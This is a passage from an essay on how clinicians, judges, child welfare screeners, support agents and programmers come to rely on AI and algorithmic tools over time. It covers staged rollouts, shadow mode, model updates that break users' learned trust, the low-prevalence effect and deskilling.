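Doctors can also lose interest in a tool that seems to make their work easier. In August 2026, Chin, Zhu and colleagues posted a medRxiv preprint about a generative AI tool that summarizes patients' records. The trial's registration, UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, describes a 90-day comparison of 284 outpatient physicians, half of whom had the tool, before the health system released it to everyone.

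Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) reports that the share of clinicians who used the tool at least once a month fell from 88.7% to 66.2%. They interacted with 21.5% of the summaries in the first month and 10.5% in the third. Clinicians with the tool reported burnout that was 0.20 points lower and a workload that was 27.4 points lower on a 400-point scale. The tool saved them only 1.2 seconds per charting session.

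Two thirds of the clinicians were still using the tool at the end, so "reject" is too strong a word. The software also produced 74,474 summaries automatically, whether or not anyone needed them, and a doctor who knows a patient well has little reason to open one. Clinicians may have tried the tool for every patient at first and then learned which patients it was useful for, which would be a good result.

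There are also signs of dissatisfaction. Of the clinicians surveyed, 57.1% raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limitations. Its net promoter score was −22, meaning that the share of users unlikely to recommend it exceeded the share who would strongly recommend it by 22 percentage points. We can't say whether the dissatisfaction reflected reasoned refusal or algorithm aversion without knowing how often the summaries were wrong and how often doctors make similar mistakes when they read the record themselves.

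The clinicians knew which group they were in and rated their own burnout, so their expectations could explain some of the difference in burnout between the groups. The lower burnout is therefore not strong evidence that clinicians were wrong to use the tool less.

### Late adopters of AI note-taking

AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's note, offer a clearer benefit. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes or to neither, but those given a scribe used it in only about 30% of their visits.

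Some people who resist at first become regular users. TechTarget's *How health systems are winning over late adopters of AI scribes* reports on a panel of health system leaders in the summer of 2026. Johnathan Lyon of Hawse Health, a clinic group in rural West Virginia, said the people most opposed to the AI scribe now use it the most, and that opinions improved within six months. At Rome Health in New York State, some clinicians still preferred typing and dictation two years after the rollout began. Michael Attilio, its chief medical information officer, now writes prompts and templates for them. He says uptake was better with a scribe whose notes clinicians could customize.

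Heidi, which sells the scribe, hosted the panel with members of its own customer advisory board, so these are probably among its more successful introductions. Still, the difference in time saved could explain why use might grow for a scribe and shrink for a chart summary. Lyon's clinicians report saving two hours a day, which they would notice within a week, but nobody would notice saving 1.2 seconds. More use also doesn't show that clinicians catch the scribe's mistakes, since a doctor who signs every draft without reading it would also use it heavily.

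### Putting the tool on probation

A hospital can find many of these problems before most of its staff see the tool. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals. A senior cardiologist said that AI "needs to prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". Abu Assab and colleagues call this attitude "professional probation". Many interviewees were talking about tools they expected to use in future, so they described what they would want rather than how they behave.

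They wanted local proof for specific reasons. An infectious disease specialist pointed out that antibiotic resistance in Jordan differs from that in the United States, so a model trained on American prescriptions could recommend the wrong drug. A senior oncology nurse said she would trust a tool if the hospital had verified it, because she could not evaluate an algorithm herself. A hospital that verifies a tool takes on a responsibility, because staff like her may also trust it in cases that nobody checked.

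In a staged introduction, the tool serves its probation in steps:

| Stage | What happens | What the hospital can learn | What it can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The tool runs on live cases, but staff don't see its output | How many alerts it produces, for whom and when | How staff would respond |
| Local accuracy check | Reviewers compare the hidden output with what happened to the patients | Error rates and patterns at this hospital | Whether staff would notice the errors |
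| Small pilot | A few clinicians see the output and use it | Technical faults, interruptions, confusing displays | How less willing colleagues will react |
| Wider release | Everyone receives the tool, ideally some units before others | Use and reliance under normal conditions | Long-term effects, unless the hospital keeps measuring |

NYU Langone Health in New York follows a similar sequence, which Paul Testa, its chief health informatics officer, describes in TechTarget's *6 clinician training strategies for AI clinical decision support*. The hospital first runs a tool in the background for months. It then shows live alerts to a small group, such as physician leaders in the emergency department, who judge whether the alerts are accurate, timely and relevant. The hospital also uses what it learns at these stages to shape the training for everyone else.

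### What shadow mode can and can't measure

A hospital can measure a tool's accuracy most clearly in shadow mode, when the tool's alarms are hidden from staff. Nobody treats a patient in response to a hidden alarm, so treatment can't obscure whether the alarm was correct.

The hospital should record when each alert would have appeared and whether it was right. If most sepsis alerts come after the doctor has ordered blood cultures, the tool will mainly flag cases that doctors already suspect. This check could have predicted the complaints of Duke's physicians before the phone calls began.

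An accuracy check needs enough patients with the disease. If a tool catches 160 of 200 sepsis cases, its true detection rate is probably between 74% and 85%, and the range is wider with fewer cases. Sepsis occurred in 2.1% of visits at the TREWS hospitals, so collecting 200 cases would take about 9,600 visits. Checking the tool separately for children or for patients with kidney disease would take longer.

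Shadow mode cannot show how clinicians respond to a tool, because they never see its alerts and so cannot ignore, misread or blindly follow them. Penda's staff discovered by watching clinicians at work that AI Consult's comments often arrived too late to use. Clinicians also gain no experience with a tool in shadow mode, so even months of it test the tool without giving its users a transition period.

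The hospital can make up for this by saving the wrong alerts and missed cases it finds, which trainers could then use for failure practice.

### Pilots and wider release

A pilot tests the tool under real working conditions. Colin Walsh of Vanderbilt University Medical Center told TechTarget that simulated practice can't fully replace this, because clinicians in a simulation have set aside time for it and aren't being paged. A few users are enough to find problems such as a window that covers the medication list or an alert that appears after the patient has left.

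Small pilots are not enough to show how all clinicians will behave. If one clinician in ten would follow a tool uncritically, a pilot with ten randomly chosen clinicians has a 35% chance of including no such clinician. Hospitals also rarely choose participants at random. Physician leaders who help test a tool are likely to know more about it than a junior doctor on a night shift, and may feel freer to overrule it.

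Enthusiasm in a pilot may not last either. Inova Health System tried an AI tool for summarizing hospital patients' records with 22 clinicians and got a net promoter score of +58, according to an abstract published by the American Medical Informatics Association. In the UCLA trial, a summary tool from the same company, Epic, scored −22. The tools were for different kinds of patients, so the comparison doesn't show that pilots inflate scores, but it would be unwise to predict a hospital-wide reaction from 22 people.

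A hospital can learn much more from the wider release if it chooses at random who gets the tool first, because those still waiting serve as a comparison group. Inova followed its pilot with a randomized study that introduces the tool in steps. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a similar plan. After attending physicians had rated the quality of AI-written clinical note drafts, NYU Langone planned to turn the tool on for only some clinicians and compare the two groups on the quality of their notes and the time they spent on them.

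Hospitals often measure only use during this stage. Mayo Clinic looks at adoption after 90 days, including how often individual clinicians return to a tool. At UCLA, two thirds of clinicians were still active in the third month but opened summaries half as often as in the first, a decline that a single figure at 90 days would have missed. Testa says that clinicians at NYU Langone dismissed fewer alerts once the first screen showed how much each factor contributed to the recommendation. He gives no numbers and doesn't say whether the alerts they stopped dismissing were correct.

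### Staged or immediate release

None of these studies compares staged with immediate release. The trials at UCLA and Inova compare people who have a tool with people who don't, and all five TREWS hospitals introduced the alert in stages. Educators met with clinicians while the alert ran in the background, then a subset of users tried it, and then the hospital switched it on in every emergency and inpatient unit. Clinicians responded to 89% of alerts after that last step. Staging could explain this, but so could the tool's accuracy, its unobtrusive icon or the weekly emails about its use.

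One argument for staged introduction is that first impressions affect trust. In the Berlin experiment, students needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain the trust they lost after one early failure. A hospital can spare its staff such a failure by fixing the tool's worst faults in shadow mode. But if the tool then makes almost no errors in the first few weeks, staff may check it less and be unprepared for its first serious error. Having staff practice with the errors from shadow mode might prevent this.

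Staging also delays the benefits of a good tool. If an alert would save one life a month, running it only in the background for six months would mean six deaths it could have prevented. A hospital has to weigh those deaths against the harm that an unchecked tool could do. The balance depends on how much evidence already exists from similar hospitals. A tool that has performed well in several of them may need only a short local check, while one with results only from its developer should get a longer check.

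A health system with many hospitals could test immediate release against staged release. It would run the tool in shadow mode in every hospital, then randomly assign half of them to immediate release and half to a pilot followed by wider release. Six months after each hospital's full release, researchers would compare how often staff acted on correct alerts, acted on false ones, and caught cases the tool had missed.

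## Deployments outside medicine

Most clinical studies end within months, so they can't show what professionals do once a tool is no longer new. Courts and child protection agencies have used risk scores for much longer, and researchers have followed customer support agents and programmers in their ordinary work. The useful questions about each group are whether use of the tool rose or fell over time, whether people followed it selectively, and what feedback they received about its errors.

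### Bail decisions in Kentucky

A 2011 Kentucky law made a risk assessment mandatory in every bail decision, in which a judge sets the conditions for releasing a defendant before trial. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* examines the law's effects in more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more defendants, and both changes faded as judges returned to their previous habits.

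Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. Judges may have noticed this and lost confidence in the scores. But the increase doesn't show that the scores were wrong. Releasing more people nearly always has this effect, because a defendant in jail can't miss a hearing.

The judges' initial response also doesn't show that they trusted the predictions. Alex Albright examined a change in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013 that altered the recommendations attached to the risk predictions but not the predictions themselves. The recommendations affected judges' decisions independently of the predictions. Whatever a judge thinks of the score, they might follow a recommendation to release someone because it gives them some protection if the defendant commits a crime.

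### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's tool is a points checklist filled in by a prosecutor or probation officer, much simpler than most hospital AI. It estimates whether someone convicted of a drug, larceny or fraud offence will be convicted of another felony within three years. Courts across the state have used it since July 2002 to identify low-risk defendants. For these defendants, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends "diversion", which means probation, another alternative to jail, or a shorter jail term instead of prison.

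Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that judges diverted 44% of defendants who were recommended for diversion and 16% of those who were not. The gap of 28 percentage points exaggerates the tool's influence, because judges would have treated many low-risk defendants leniently anyway. Stevenson and Doleac therefore compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. Those who barely qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

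This influence was greatest in the first two years. When Stevenson and Doleac repeated the comparison for later years, the effect on sentences was smaller, and in most periods they could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low-risk defendants whom judges diverted also gradually fell, from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017.

Stevenson and Doleac offer two explanations. Judges may have paid attention to the tool at first because it was new and training sessions reminded them to use it, or they may have tried it and not found it useful. Regular reminders might have kept up its use if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, reminders would have pushed judges to use a tool they had good reason to ignore.

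The tool predicted reoffending, but only weakly. Among defendants who were not incarcerated, the tenth with the highest scores had a reconviction rate 14 percentage points higher than the tenth with the lowest scores. Yet the scores explained less than 2% of the variation in who reoffended. A more complex model that Stevenson and Doleac built from similar records did no better.

Judges could hardly have learned how accurate the tool was by using it. The worksheets gave a score in points but no probability of reoffending, and a new conviction could take years. If 8% of low-risk defendants and 16% of the others reoffended, a judge would have to follow about 250 people from each group for three years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

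Judges followed the tool selectively, mostly for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Courts have traditionally been lenient with young people because they consider them less culpable. The checklist counts youth as a major risk, adding 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more previous adult incarcerations.

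A judge can accept that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still reject a jail sentence. Appropriate reliance is hard to define in such cases, because counting every departure from the risk score as under-reliance would treat a difference in values as a mistake.

Stevenson and Doleac also looked for signs that judges overruled the tool when its risk score was wrong, and found none. Among defendants with the same score, those whom judges diverted did not differ in risk from the rest, according to the researchers' own model. But that model couldn't include anything a judge learned from the defendant's behaviour in court.

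Reoffending also did not fall among defendants sentenced by the half of judges who followed the tool most closely, as measured by how much their sentences responded to the cutoff. Sentences for Black defendants in these courts rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges more often made exceptions for white defendants with high scores. The peer-reviewed version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), likewise reports no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

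Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders authorizes longer sentences for people with high scores and never recommends shorter ones, yet sentences for rape fell by roughly 24% on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer giving a lenient sentence when they could point to a low score to deflect blame if the person reoffended.

Stevenson and Doleac cite a statewide survey of Virginia judges in which only half said they always or almost always considered the risk score. One judge commented, "I also don't go to psychics". *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a recidivism score, argues that researchers have no empirical basis for the common worry that officials will follow risk scores blindly.

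### Wrong scores at a child abuse hotline

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most reports, based on public records about the family. If the tool predicts a high enough risk of the county later removing a child from the home, it labels the report "mandatory screen-in", and screeners then need a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

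A software fault made some database searches return zeros, so the tool calculated some scores from incomplete information. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study how screeners responded to wrong scores. They calculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the screeners' decisions up to December 2017. Most displayed scores were correct or nearly so.

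Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after they started using the tool, but they chose different ones. They investigated 71% of the reports that met the criteria for the mandatory label, up from 58%, and the increase lasted throughout the 17 months of data. The need for a supervisor's approval may have helped sustain the increase. A Virginia judge, by contrast, could ignore a recommendation for diversion and still comply with the sentencing guidelines.

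| What the screen showed | Was it right? | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| Mandatory label | All cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label | Label shown by mistake | 57% |

Screeners compensated well for scores that were too low, and so avoided many omission errors, but they compensated less well for scores that were too high. Below the highest scores, they investigated reports with inflated scores about as often as reports with correct ones, and they investigated more than half of the reports mistakenly labeled mandatory. However, many of those families may have been just below the cutoff, and screeners would have investigated some of them without a tool.

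De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges discounted recommendations that were mistakenly high, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly low. Professionals who catch errors in one direction may therefore miss them in the other, so a hospital should measure missed problems and false alarms separately.

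The Allegheny screeners may have recognized that some scores were wrong, or they may have decided mainly from the phone call and the family's records, so that a wrong score had little influence. The second explanation better fits the finding that, among reports that should have carried the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

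The screeners also corrected for the fault, apparently without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the screeners might have noticed it if the screen had displayed the data behind each score. But screeners might have trusted that display and stopped opening the original records. Those records were still correct, which made this fault easier to work around than one where a model draws the wrong conclusion from correct data.

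The later investigations provide some independent evidence that the screeners' decisions were sound. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. Nobody can make the same comparison for families the screeners chose not to investigate.

These screeners' colleagues had all once made decisions without the tool, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later could correct its errors just as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that senior screeners investigated more reports, while less experienced screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely. Newer staff may have relied on the tool too much, but following the scores could also have been reasonable, since most were accurate.

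### Learning the tool's limits without being taught

The county gave screeners little official information about how the tool worked. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed the hotline's workers and observed them on the job. The workers had used the scores they saw each day to form their own beliefs about what the tool could and couldn't do. They also knew things about families that the model did not take into account, and felt pressure from the organization to follow the tool.

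Some beliefs formed this way can be right. The displayed score is the highest for any child in the report, so large families tend to score higher even if no child is at unusual risk. A screener could notice this after enough calls, but the county could also have explained it in one sentence.

Kawakami and colleagues also found that what the tool predicts is partly different from what screeners assess. The tool predicts whether the county will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child, while a screener has to decide whether the child is safe now. As in Virginia, disagreement between the user and the tool doesn't prove that either made a prediction error.

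It is still unclear whether the screeners' overrides made their decisions more accurate overall. One research team first found that the tool alone was 4.5% more accurate than workers using it, then found in a second analysis that it was 2% less accurate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) withdrew any clear conclusion about whether the tool alone or workers using it did better.

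They still found that following the tool automatically would have produced larger racial disparities than the workers' actual decisions. Rittenhouse (2026) compared decisions before and after the tool's introduction and found that the tool reduced disparities between Black and white children in investigations and removals from home. These findings are compatible because workers can use a score to correct some of their own habits while overruling it when it would widen the gap.

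*Better Together?* (2025), a separate field experiment on a child protection tool, also found a smaller racial gap in investigations among low-risk children when workers had access to the score. The researchers suggest that workers may have stopped judging low-risk Black children against a misleading stereotype. In that case, the score would have helped by giving workers a better standard of comparison.

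### Suggested replies in customer support

Customer support agents can find out much sooner whether a suggestion was good, because the customer answers within minutes. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggests replies during online chats (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025). *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review that covers an earlier version of the paper, reports that productivity and customer satisfaction rose. New and less skilled agents benefited most, while the most skilled did not benefit significantly.

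Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted a suggestion as followed if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and this share rose over the months. Experienced agents followed fewer suggestions at first but caught up with newer colleagues after about five months.

Agents who followed more suggestions tended to gain more. Productivity rose by close to 25% among the fifth of agents who followed the most suggestions at the beginning, and by about 10% among the fifth who followed the fewest. But the researchers did not randomly assign agents to follow suggestions, so those who followed more may have had more to learn, or may have handled problems for which the assistant gave better answers.

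The increase in use also doesn't show that agents became better at rejecting wrong suggestions. When the assistant temporarily stopped working, agents who had used it for some time still handled chats faster than they had before its introduction. This suggests that they had learned good answers from it, but not that they had learned where it fails.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a survey of agents at the Chinese company Alibaba that gives a rough idea of how selective such users are. When asked how often they followed the AI assistant's suggestions, 47.1% said sometimes, 41.6% often, 4.6% always and 6.7% never. Nearly nine in ten therefore said they followed some suggestions and not others, but their answers don't show whether they chose well.

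### Programmers who misjudged their own speed

Programmers also get quick feedback, since faulty code often fails as soon as they run it. But METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, found in 2025 that this feedback did not correct their beliefs about how much time AI saved them. It recruited 16 experienced developers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

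Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated the reduction at 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

The developers used fewer than half of the AI's code suggestions and spent time reviewing and correcting its output. They could see whether the code worked, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI, so ordinary experience gave them little reason to revise their estimate.

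The slowdown itself is out of date because coding tools have improved greatly since early 2025. In February 2026, METR reported early results from a larger follow-up. Developers from the first study now seemed to take about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, although both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

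If developers from the first study really save 18% of their time now, their old belief that AI saved them 20% has become nearly correct. It would have become so because the tools improved, which would not show that the developers had learned to judge their own speed.

### What carries over to clinical work

| Setting | Use over time | Did users follow the tool selectively? | Feedback on errors |
|---|---|---|---|
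| Bail in Kentucky | Early changes faded | Unclear | Visible only for released defendants |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Influence greatest in the first two years | Yes, largely by age | Takes years and is incomplete |
| Allegheny hotline | Increase lasted at least 17 months | Yes, especially when scores were too low | Investigations reveal some false alarms, while misses may stay hidden |
| Customer support | Rose over several months | Agents at Alibaba said so | Customers usually reply within minutes |
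| METR's 2025 trial | Not a test of this | Developers rejected most suggestions | Quick for faulty code, none for lost time |

Use of the tools rose where feedback was fast and fell where it was slow, but five cases can't show that feedback was the cause. The tools also differed in quality and in how much pressure people were under to use them. Allegheny's screeners got slow and partial feedback but kept using their tool, perhaps because of the supervisor rule. METR's developers got fast feedback and still misjudged the benefit, so speed alone is not enough. The feedback also has to be about the belief that needs correcting.

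The feedback doctors get on an AI tool's output depends on the task. A doctor who reads an AI-written note just after seeing the patient is like a customer support agent, because both can check the output right away, in the doctor's case against a fresh memory. A doctor who uses a tool to predict readmission is closer to a judge, because neither can check a prediction when it is made. Hospitals therefore shouldn't expect experience with an AI scribe to teach doctors how far to trust a risk score.

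The most useful lesson for hospitals from the hotline is to keep the original evidence easy to check. Screeners could correct for wrong scores because they still heard the call and could open the records. Radiologists who look at the scan themselves have the same advantage, but doctors who read only an AI summary of a patient's history may miss a serious illness that the summary leaves out.

METR's trial is a reason to time clinicians' work directly. The clinicians at Hawse Health may be right that their AI scribe saves them two hours a day, but the developers in the trial were also confident they had saved time. A hospital could check by comparing how long clinicians take to finish their notes on randomly chosen days with and without the scribe.

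The decline in use among judges applies less directly to hospitals, because judges are independent, whereas hospital managers can coach staff and track their responses, as Penda did. But Virginia's experience shows that use in the first months can be a poor guide to later use, particularly if training sessions are still prompting people to use the tool.

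## When the transition ends: model updates, rare errors and fading skills

By the end of a good transition period, a doctor knows roughly when to follow a tool and when to overrule it. Premise 5 in the argument for such periods is that this gain lasts. It may not, because the supplier can change the tool, the doctor can stop checking it, or the doctor's skill can fade.

### A more accurate version that leads to more mistakes

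*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a tool to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The tool is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 of a doctor's 1,000 patients are elderly. The doctor follows the tool's output for these patients. For the other 800, the doctor checks the output, catches 80% of the errors and never overrules a correct output.

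| Patients | Old version: tool's errors | Old version: doctor's wrong decisions | New version: tool's errors | New version: doctor's wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 younger (doctor checks) | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 elderly (doctor follows) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

The new version makes 30 fewer errors, but the doctor, who had calibrated her trust to the old version, makes twice as many wrong decisions. She also spends time checking 800 outputs that are now all correct. A colleague who always follows the tool without checking would go from 50 wrong decisions to 20.

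Bansal and colleagues measure how well an update preserves what users have learned with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

In the example, the score is 930 out of 950, or 98%. That high score doesn't make the update safe, because all 20 new errors are in cases the doctor no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues also define a "locally compatible" update, which adds no errors in cases where the user trusts the tool. To apply that standard, a hospital would have to know when its staff trust the tool.

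The researchers tested the effect of updates with a game for paid online workers. An AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Workers could accept its answer, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and cost them 16 if it was wrong, or have the computer work out the correct answer for no pay. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

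Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update added no new errors. If it added new errors, they did worse than people whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn when it made mistakes.

The pay scheme made this result likely. A worker who already knew exactly when to accept could gain only 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 objects, less than the penalty for one wrong acceptance. On the other hand, workers saw the outcome after every object, and clinicians without such immediate feedback could take much longer to relearn a tool's weak spots.

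Bansal and colleagues also simulated updates to models that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. They trained the first version of each model on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. The second versions were more accurate overall but made errors on between 24% and 60% of the cases that the first versions had got right. Few suppliers will increase their training data 25-fold between releases, so ordinary updates may be less disruptive.

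Developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training:

total penalty = penalty for all errors + λ × penalty for errors on cases the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible, but eventually less accurate. In the simulations, compatibility could increase somewhat with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) proposes tailoring updates to individual users to improve this trade-off.

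### Telling staff what has changed

A hospital that buys access to a large language model usually can't retrain it, and the supplier may revise it often. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Holly Wiberg of Carnegie Mellon University therefore recommends that health systems automate regular checks of model performance. Ashish Atreja, a former chief digital health officer at UC Davis Health, says most organizations have no way to monitor their models continuously. Jonathan Kron, who runs a company that interprets blood tests with AI, wants every tool to carry a label that includes the date the model last changed.

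These are individual opinions, two of them from people who run AI companies, and they don't establish what hospitals tell their staff. Doctors could at least learn from a date on a label that their experience may be outdated, but not which of their habits had stopped working. Penda's engineers changed AI Consult's prompt during the month meant for clinicians to get used to it, so some of what clinicians learned in the first week may have been wrong by the fourth.

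Before switching, a hospital can run both versions on the same past cases and look for groups of patients where the old version was right and the new one is wrong. In the example, the new version fails for 10% of elderly patients. A test set with 30 elderly patients would have a 96% chance of revealing at least one failure, whereas a doctor who sees two elderly patients a week would need 15 weeks to see as many patients. The hospital could then tell staff that the tool has become less reliable for elderly patients, which is more useful than telling them that its accuracy has risen to 98%. If the tool is a language model, the hospital should run each case several times, because the answers can vary.

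### When the tool is almost always right

Users who check an accurate tool rarely find an error. If a check takes one minute and the tool errs once in 500 cases, a doctor who checks every case and catches every error spends more than eight hours checking for each one she finds. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that if AI models rarely make errors, clinicians may become less vigilant and miss the few that occur.

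People also tend to overlook things they rarely find. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched for a target that was either common (in about half of the trials) or rare (mostly 2% to 5%). When the target was rare, people were much quicker to decide that it was absent. They could still tell targets from other items about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting one. In individual experiments, making targets rare has raised the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%.

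The shift was not significantly smaller for radiologists and airport security officers than for novices. The true shift may be smaller than the calculated average for all these groups, because the analysis showed signs that small studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

The targets in these experiments were letters, weapons and tumours, not a tool's errors. But a doctor reviewing AI output is also looking for something rare, and may conclude too easily that nothing is wrong. The Berlin students did no worse after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, though a good hospital tool could go hundreds of cases without a visible error.

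The shift was larger in studies that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues think this is because most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find. Telling doctors the outcome of every case could therefore give them an accurate idea of a tool's error rate but still make them worse at catching its errors.

Some clinicians see an advantage in a tool that makes obvious mistakes. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026), eight psychiatrists in Dubai tried an AI scribe for the first time, with trained people playing the patients. One noticed that the scribe had invented findings, such as recording a patient's mood as euphoric when it wasn't. In the discussion afterwards, a psychiatrist said, "It's a good thing that it does not work 100% accurately",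 and predicted that people would otherwise rely on it too much after ten or twenty sessions.

The psychiatrists had only just started using the scribe, so this is a guess about what would happen later. Noticing obvious mistakes may also do little to help doctors catch subtle ones. When a psychiatrist asked whether a patient could hear any voices, the scribe wrote that the patient "denied auditory hallucinations". The psychiatrist praised the wording, but Bokhari and colleagues warn that such wording may imply a formal assessment that didn't take place. A doctor who corrects an obvious mistake like "euphoric" could easily leave this wording in the record.

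### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports remind them what to look for with threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. This is safer than keeping doctors alert by leaving errors in a medical tool, which would harm patients. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that the system makes threats more frequent, gives screeners regular feedback and records how many of the fake threats they find. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

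Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the fake threats. They may find fewer real ones, since the fakes can be easy to recognize. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to have a threat that was merged badly with the luggage or placed where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They saw these flaws in 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that screeners could learn to look for badly merged images instead of weapons.

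Real threats are so rare that airports can't easily measure whether the fake ones help screeners find them. Better evidence comes from *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), in which students searched for a T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary trials contained a T. In one version, the researchers scattered 50 test trials among 250 ordinary ones. Every test trial contained a T, and the students saw where it was after answering. They then found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, test trials raised detection from 68% to 76%.

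The benefit did not extend to other targets. When students had to look for both T and O but the test trials always contained the same one, they got no better at finding the other. They looked first at items that resembled the letter they had seen most often in the tests. Failure practice in Berlin had a similar limit, as training with missed alarms did not help with wrong diagnoses.

The tests seem to have worked by making targets appear more common, not through the feedback itself. That would also explain why feedback made things worse in Caruso and colleagues' analysis. Feedback on every trial reminds people how rare the target is, while test trials that always contain it make it seem more common.

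### Test cases for clinicians

A radiology department could try something similar by adding old scans containing tumours that the AI tool did not mark to the day's worklist. Straight after the radiologist read one of these scans, the software would display a message that it was a test. Errors saved from shadow mode should look realistic because the tool actually made them, and the department should include several kinds of error.

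Altering the tool's output for a real patient would be much riskier. If a doctor accepts a planted error and the software fails to withdraw it in time, the patient could receive the wrong treatment. Using old scans avoids this risk, but a similar approach wouldn't work for a sepsis alarm on a ward, because nurses would notice that the patient didn't exist. For such tools, short sessions away from patients are probably the best substitute.

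It is also unclear whether a tolerable number of tests would be enough. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, one trial in six was a test. A radiologist who reads 60 scans a day would have to read 12 extra ones to match that rate. One test in every hundred scans would be more practical, but might have little effect.

The department should also include difficult old cases that the tool got right, and count how often radiologists wrongly reject its output, so that staff don't just become warier. Managers would also have to decide who sees the results. Airports use their results to take screeners off the job, which gives screeners a strong reason to pay attention, but the same policy might lead doctors to resist the scheme.

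### Colonoscopy without the AI

Even a doctor who checks every output can catch only the errors she is able to recognize. *Deskilling* is the loss of an ability through lack of use. The best-known evidence of it in medical AI comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

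The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

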